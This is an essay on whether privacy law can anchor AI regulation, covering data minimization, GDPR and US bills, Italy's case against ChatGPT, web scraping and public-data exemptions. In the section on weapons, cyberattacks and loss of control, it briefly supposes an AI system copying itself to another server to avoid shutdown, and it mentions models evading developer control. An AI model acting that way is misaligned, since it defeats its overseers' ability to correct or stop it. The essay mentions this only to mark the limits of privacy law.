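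The AI Now Institute, which Amba Kak helps lead, considers general principles such as those in the GDPR "woefully underenforced" and prefers outright bans on particular harmful uses. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI, 2024) similarly argued that even privacy laws that explicitly cover algorithmic decisions do too little to govern the data in AI systems. It wanted companies to ask permission before collecting data, instead of leaving people to opt out.

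### The debate over minimization and AI

On June 5, 2024, FPF held a debate on the motion that data minimization is compatible with AI development. It took place at the Washington event where Polonetsky announced FPF's Center for AI. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin Procter, opposed the motion, and Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology, defended it.

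Tene argued that AI is valuable because it discovers correlations nobody had thought to look for, so limiting its data limits its intelligence. Jain replied that more data is not necessarily better and that some sources are unreliable. Polonetsky told Hendrix a few weeks later that the majority of the audience had voted for Tene's side, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Forward* reports a 50-50 split. In both accounts, Jain won people over during the debate. Either way, a conference audience's vote is weak evidence about AI.

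The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (2025) gives a more careful version of Tene's point. The centre, a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, observes that developers often learn which data matter only by testing a model, so they cannot always say in advance what is necessary. But it also supports Jain's case by proposing a test in which a developer reduces the dataset, sees how the results change, and checks whether the benefit of extra data levels off. For many systems, a company can therefore measure how much data is necessary. The centre also cites a case in which France's regulator refused a drug company access to the records of every active patient at the medical centers in a prostate cancer study. Most of those patients did not have the disease.

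Generative AI is a harder case because its developers want data for purposes they cannot yet list. State laws that limit data to the purpose for which the consumer gave it cover only personal data, and some allow product improvement. The lawyer Reed Freeman therefore overstates their effect in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025) when he says that under such a limit, "You can't train." His claim is closer to the truth for a company that wants to train a general model on its customers' private conversations.

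Another lawyer in the article, Eduardo Ustaran, cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a good model can need much less data, but DeepSeek's published figures do not support this. It trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, which is close to the roughly 15 trillion Meta reported for Llama 3. DeepSeek saved mainly on computing. Calli Schroeder of the advocacy group EPIC makes a better case for Jain's side in the same article, arguing that developers who do not curate their data build models on conspiracy theories and errors.

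Concern about bias gives companies a respectable reason to collect more data. An employer that holds no data on applicants' race may be unable to tell whether its software treats Black applicants worse. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership reports that the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein consider large datasets compatible with data minimization when developers need them to prevent biased results. But an employer can often test for bias on a representative sample, under tight controls, without keeping every applicant's race on file indefinitely. And adding records about the majority will not fix a dataset that contains too few people from a minority.

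Legislators can resolve much of this conflict by explicitly permitting bias testing. The ADPPA exempted self-testing from its ban on discrimination but did not list testing as a permitted purpose, so a company would have had to justify it under another purpose, such as complying with a legal obligation.

Polonetsky described the debate as a conflict between legitimate values and did not take a side: "more data, more accuracy, more risk." He noted that health researchers use location data to serve poor and minority communities better, but that people in those communities may reasonably fear what a government would do with it. Anne Flanagan went a little further and suggested that companies might sometimes need to process more data than minimization normally allows, for example to identify children online.

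On the evidence so far, Jain's argument is stronger for systems that make decisions about people, where the purpose is clear and a company can test which data it needs, and Tene's is stronger for general-purpose models. AI agents, which automatically select the data they retrieve, may make minimization even harder. The Future of Privacy Forum is still working on this problem and held a roundtable on minimization and agents in October 2026, according to its *Center for Artificial Intelligence* page.

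### A rejected rental application

Suppose a rental company uses software to score apartment applicants, and the software rejects one. In one version of this case, nobody reviews the score. In the second, a clerk approves every score without looking at anything else.

The outcome depends on some assumptions about coverage. The company has $30 million in annual revenue and handles data on 250,000 people a year, enough for the SECURE Data Act and California's law to apply but too few for it to be a large data holder under the ADPPA. It wrote the software itself and uses only what applicants submit. The source of the data matters because many landlords buy reports from screening companies, and both the SECURE Data Act and California's law exempt much of the data that federal credit-reporting law already covers. The example also places the same company in Europe for the GDPR and treats the two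 bills as if Congress had passed them as written.

| Law | No human review | Clerk approves every score | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Banned unless an exception applies | Probably the same | Impact assessment |
| California | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | The same | Risk assessment |
| ADPPA | No right over the decision | No right over the decision | Design evaluation |
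| SECURE Data Act | Notice and opt-out | No notice of automation or opt-out | None |

Under the GDPR, the company would probably argue that it needs the software to enter into a lease. Regulators have read this exception narrowly, and a landlord who could easily ask an employee to read the applications might not qualify. Even if the company qualified, the applicant could demand a human review. Having a clerk approve the scores changes little, because someone who approves every score without considering anything else looks like the token reviewer that regulators disregard. California law leads to the same result more directly, because the clerk does not analyze other relevant information.

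The ADPPA would have treated the two versions alike for a different reason. Its definition included software that only helps a person decide, so in both versions the company would have had to do a design evaluation if it had built the software itself. If it had bought the software, only the developer would have had to do one. The applicant would have had no right to have the decision reviewed, though the bill would have prohibited discriminatory use of the data and limited what the company could ask for.

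Under the SECURE Data Act, if no clerk is involved, the company must tell applicants in advance that software will decide and how to opt out, and it may not turn people away for opting out. Opting out might still come too late, because the company has up to 45 days to respond to a request and the apartment may be gone by then. Once a clerk starts approving scores, the company can say that a human was involved, and the applicant loses the right to opt out. The applicant is then protected mostly by the general limit on data, which depends on the company's own disclosures, and by a ban on discrimination that federal law already prohibits.

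The bill would also displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions. The Future of Privacy Forum cautions that opponents of a state law would have to challenge it in court, so California's rules would not disappear immediately. But the rental company would have a strong argument that those rules no longer applied, and the applicant could end up with fewer rights than before Congress acted.

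Polonetsky's case for building AI regulation on privacy law therefore depends on which privacy law Congress passes. The ADPPA would have required assessments and set real limits on data, but legislators would still have needed to add a right to human review. Under the SECURE Data Act, they would have to write nearly all the protections for this applicant themselves, and the states could probably no longer write them instead.

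## What privacy law does not reach

The rental applicant is an easy case for privacy law, because a company holds a file on a known person and uses it to make a decision about them. Many fears about AI do not fit this pattern. Even the GDPR governs only personal data, and it is not always clear whether an AI system contains any. Polonetsky has acknowledged some of these difficulties.

### Does a model contain personal data?

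In the April 2023 podcast for Red Clover Advisors, Polonetsky said ChatGPT could write a "pretty darn good" biography of him but got his college and law school wrong, even though both were listed correctly on Wikipedia and FPF's website. He and his colleagues had been asking whether a model like this contains personal information at all.

Unlike a database, a language model has no entry for each person. Its developer feeds it text and adjusts billions of numbers until it is good at predicting which words come next. "Polonetsky" usually follows "Jules", and "privacy" tends to appear nearby. When someone asks for a biography, the model produces likely words, so it can name a plausible law school instead of the right one. Polonetsky's name is probably unique, but a model asked about a John Green might mix up the lives of several people.

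This makes it hard to apply the right to correct one's data. A bank with the wrong address for a customer can find the entry and change it. OpenAI has no such entry to change for Polonetsky's law school, and correcting the training data might not help, since the web pages he mentioned were already accurate.

Deletion is just as difficult. The developer could remove every page about a person from its training data, but that would not change a model it had already trained. Filtering the chatbot's answers would hide the information from users but also leave the model unchanged. Polonetsky mentioned a privacy consultant who had sent OpenAI a deletion request. He said that when he tried the consultant's name himself, ChatGPT no longer returned it. His test could not show whether OpenAI had changed the model or only filtered its answers.

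A regulator could also order a company to delete the model. King and Meinhardt note in their Stanford white paper, *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024), that the FTC has settled several cases by requiring companies to delete models built on improperly acquired data. Regulators would probably hesitate to do this to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

Polonetsky was inclined to treat the model as "de facto personal information", but said FPF was "still sort of chewing through it". He was much surer that developers have to solve the problem. "It's your job to fit in the law", he said, though he expected this to take a lot of technical work. The principle is sound, but it leaves open what a regulator should do about a popular existing product that cannot do everything the law requires.

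### Italy's case against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It cited the breach and wider doubts about transparency, age checks and the legal basis for training.

OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy and restored it within weeks, after publishing a notice about training, letting people opt out and adding an age check. According to King and Meinhardt, it also let users erase information they considered inaccurate, but said that correcting it was technically impossible for now. The Garante accepted these changes, so ChatGPT returned even though users could not fully exercise their basic right under the GDPR to have inaccurate data corrected.

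Polonetsky had largely expected this. In the podcast he compared ChatGPT with Uber, which local regulators had wanted to shut down until they saw how much people liked it. He thought data protection authorities were under similar pressure to find a way to apply the law to ChatGPT.

The Garante kept investigating and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million. It had found that OpenAI used personal data to train ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026.

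The court ruled only on jurisdiction, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, but in February 2024 Ireland's regulator recognized its new Irish subsidiary as one. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland. It did not examine the alleged violations, so Ireland's regulator must now decide whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully.

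Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) identifies the annulled fine as the only final GDPR decision on the period when ChatGPT launched, but argues that regulators achieved a good deal without fines. OpenAI made changes for Italy, and Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. The Irish regulator also went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on such posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

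These interventions changed what particular companies did but did not give developers clear rules, because a settlement with one company does not establish what others may do. Regulators elsewhere have gone further on the substance. PPC Land reports that Canada's regulators concluded in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

### The European regulators' current position

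European regulators have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, even if its training data and answers include some. That December the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious, saying that a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract the personal data used in training or obtain it through prompts. Regulators therefore have to judge each model separately.

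Privacy rules are clearer about training data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft released for comment in July, applies the GDPR to personal data that developers copy from public websites. Posting on a public page does not count as consent to scraping. Since developers can rarely ask everyone for consent, the board expects most of them to rely on their legitimate interests instead. They must then show that they need the data and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh their own.

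The board also wants developers to decide in advance what they will collect. It says they should skip sites that block scrapers and some sites likely to hold sensitive data, such as social networks used mainly by minors, and filter out items such as phone numbers. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026) concludes that European regulators consider this kind of scraping "fully regulated under the GDPR". In that sense, the regulators treat AI training as ordinary data processing, as Polonetsky argues they should.

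But the EDPB also concedes that "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises this candor but criticizes the board for not always adjusting its requirements accordingly.

The board has adjusted the law's requirements in some places. A developer that scrapes twenty years of posts by people it can't readily contact may publish a notice on its own website instead of informing each person. If it scrapes a closed group of 5,000 identifiable members, it has to tell them individually. Polonetsky said that technology must fit the law, but here regulators have also relaxed the law's demands a little to accommodate the technology. Much of the protection now has to come before training, when most of the people in the data don't know that anyone is collecting it.

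### Public data in the United States

American privacy laws mostly avoid these questions by exempting "publicly available information". The SECURE Data Act would not count such information as personal data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the exemption would cover government records and any information a business "has reason to believe" was lawfully made public through widely distributed media, by the consumer, or by someone the consumer told. It would not apply if the consumer had restricted the information to a specific audience.

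Suppose a man tells a friend that he has diabetes, and the friend mentions it in a public post. An AI developer that scraped the post could argue that it had reason to believe the information was public. If the argument succeeded, the developer would not need the man's consent, even though health data normally counts as sensitive, and he could not make the developer delete the information.

According to Daniel Solove's 2025 law review article *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, California, Utah and Virginia have similarly broad exemptions. Colorado exempts only government records and information that people have made public themselves, so the friend's post would still be protected there. Solove also cites a privacy lawyer who says that most state laws would not treat everything on the internet as publicly available. Even if that is right, a company that copies billions of pages can't easily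 check who posted each fact or whether they had permission.

Scraping is Polonetsky's best example of why privacy law should come first. But the SECURE Data Act would let companies collect the data on most public pages without consent. If Congress passed it before regulating AI, it would be following the order Polonetsky wants, but AI developers could go on scraping much as they do now.

The Future of Privacy Forum warns that the bill could even displace Illinois's biometric privacy law, which led to the settlement with Clearview AI and is one of the best American examples of privacy law restraining an AI company. The bill's own definition of biometric data excludes data generated from photographs, such as those Clearview scraped online, even when a company uses that data to identify people.

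Some exemption for public data is defensible. Solove, who wants stronger limits on scraping, acknowledges that journalists need large amounts of public data to investigate how people abuse online platforms. But he argues that public information can still deserve protection because it is scattered and hard to find. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold compiled criminal histories even though the individual entries came from public records. Scraping similarly gathers scattered facts, but on a far larger scale.

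Polonetsky is open to changing the rules. He told Hendrix that people may have accepted scraping when it served search engines, but might reconsider now that they worry about who will profit and whether the creators of the content will be left out. That second worry is about copyright and competition. King and Meinhardt observe that American disputes over training data have shifted toward copyright because there is no federal privacy law. Copyright gives novelists and photographers grounds to sue, but it does little for the man with diabetes because he did not write the post.

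### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The claim that privacy law covers AI's risks is weakest for the most extreme ones. If someone used an AI model to help make a biological weapon, the useful training data would mostly be published science. That data might include researchers' names, which are personal data, but removing them would not make the model less dangerous. The weapon's victims need not appear in the data.

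Privacy law partly addresses cyberattacks. It usually requires companies to keep personal data secure, as the SECURE Data Act would, and this gives hospitals and banks some reason to strengthen their defenses. But it does not require AI developers to find out whether their models can hack into a power station.

The GDPR's rules on human review protect someone who is the subject of a particular decision, such as a loan refusal. They do not address the fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. For example, a system that copied itself to another server to avoid being shut down would not be making that kind of decision about anyone.

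Polonetsky did not try to fit these risks into privacy law. He told Hendrix that "extinction was not on the radar screen" in the earlier debates about big data and automated decisions, and cited it as an example of a new issue. His colleague Anne Flanagan said that data protection "largely, maybe not completely" covers AI from the perspective of the person, and that the risk of the technology itself is a further question. Both remarks are compatible with building AI regulation on privacy law, but they leave the most serious risks to another statute.

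California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of whose data was used. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

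The law defines such a risk as the possibility of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The incident could involve expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

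SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure, so it may not stop a reckless company from releasing a dangerous model. Still, legislators wrote it without resolving any questions about personal data, and it would make just as much sense in a state with no privacy law.

### Harm to groups from anonymized data

Privacy-enhancing technologies let organizations analyze data while revealing little or nothing about individuals. Polonetsky told Hendrix that some companies think they have no further problem once they have anonymized their data. But he conceded that a company might still learn something about a population and use it against that population "even if it doesn't invade my individual privacy". He asked where the rules would cover such a harm, and he did not say that privacy law would.

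The GDPR, at least, often does not cover decisions based on anonymous data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) confirm that such data falls outside the regulation. Suppose a health app anonymizes its records, finds high rates of depression in one neighborhood, and sells the finding to a lender and a retailer. If the lender uses it to score a named applicant, the GDPR applies again because the lender is evaluating an identifiable person. If the retailer decides not to open a store there, it has used no personal data, though the residents may lose jobs and services.

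FPF has recognized such harms for years. King and Meinhardt draw on its classification of the harms from automated systems, which includes unequal access to jobs and housing and heavier surveillance of particular groups. Discrimination law covers some of these harms, especially when the group is defined by race or sex. It helps much less when the group is defined only by where its members live or how little money they have.

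### Critics of building on privacy law

Some critics think privacy law is already too ambitious. The law professor Eric Goldman argued in May 2023, in *Privacy Law Is Devouring Internet Law (and Other Doctrines)…To Everyone's Detriment*, that scholars have defined privacy so loosely that almost any policy question can count as a privacy question. He does not want privacy experts making policy "outside their swimlanes", where he thinks they lack expertise and will give privacy too much weight against other goals. His main example is California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which he considers censorship presented as a children's privacy measure.

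Polonetsky had noticed the same expansion a few weeks earlier and was fairly relaxed about it. He told Red Clover Advisors that privacy and data protection were perhaps "eating up a lot of other issues", and that if he were founding FPF again, he might not put privacy in its name. An organization can hire people with other expertise, as FPF has done for AI, and so can a regulator. But a legislature also has to decide which agency gets the job. California sent reports of AI safety incidents to its emergency managers rather than its privacy agency, which roughly fits Goldman's argument.

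Goldman accepts that privacy experts should be included in the discussion, so his objection does little to weaken Polonetsky's narrower proposal to put rules on AI's use of personal data into privacy law. It is a much stronger objection to the claim that data protection already covers most of what people want from AI regulation.

Solove quotes Goldman and replies that privacy law, "properly conceptualized and constituted", would go a long way toward solving AI's privacy problems. This does not quite answer the point about expertise, since Goldman is worried about problems other than privacy. But it supports Polonetsky's view that legislators should not treat AI as wholly new. In a shorter article, *A regulatory roadmap to AI and privacy*, Solove compares laws that address only AI to pulling up weeds without digging out the roots.

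Solove is far less satisfied than Polonetsky with the law as it stands. He thinks it relies too much on individuals to read notices, opt out and exercise their rights against thousands of companies. These rights are also poorly suited to AI, because a model finds patterns across millions of people and each person can see only their own record. Someone with a bad credit score, for example, can correct an error in the file but can't challenge the method of scoring. "There is no easy retrofit; the foundation must be rebuilt", Solove writes. He would put more duties on companies and hold them accountable for the harm they cause.

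King and Meinhardt agree with Polonetsky that AI regulation without a comprehensive privacy law would be incomplete. But they argue that even an American GDPR would not be enough, because its principles come from the Fair Information Practices of the 1970s. Those practices were based on the assumption that governments had good reasons to keep records and only needed to keep them fairly. Legislators later extended this assumption to companies, many of which collect data by default. King and Meinhardt add that AI systems can draw inferences about people who never used them and whose data was not used in training, so those people may not know there is anything to correct or delete.

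They want regulators to follow data from its source to the finished model, and they suggest that intermediaries could manage people's data rights for them. Polonetsky could accept both ideas as improvements to privacy law. They would be harder to reconcile with the SECURE Data Act, which leaves most of the work to individual consumers and does not require companies to honor a browser signal that opts people out automatically.
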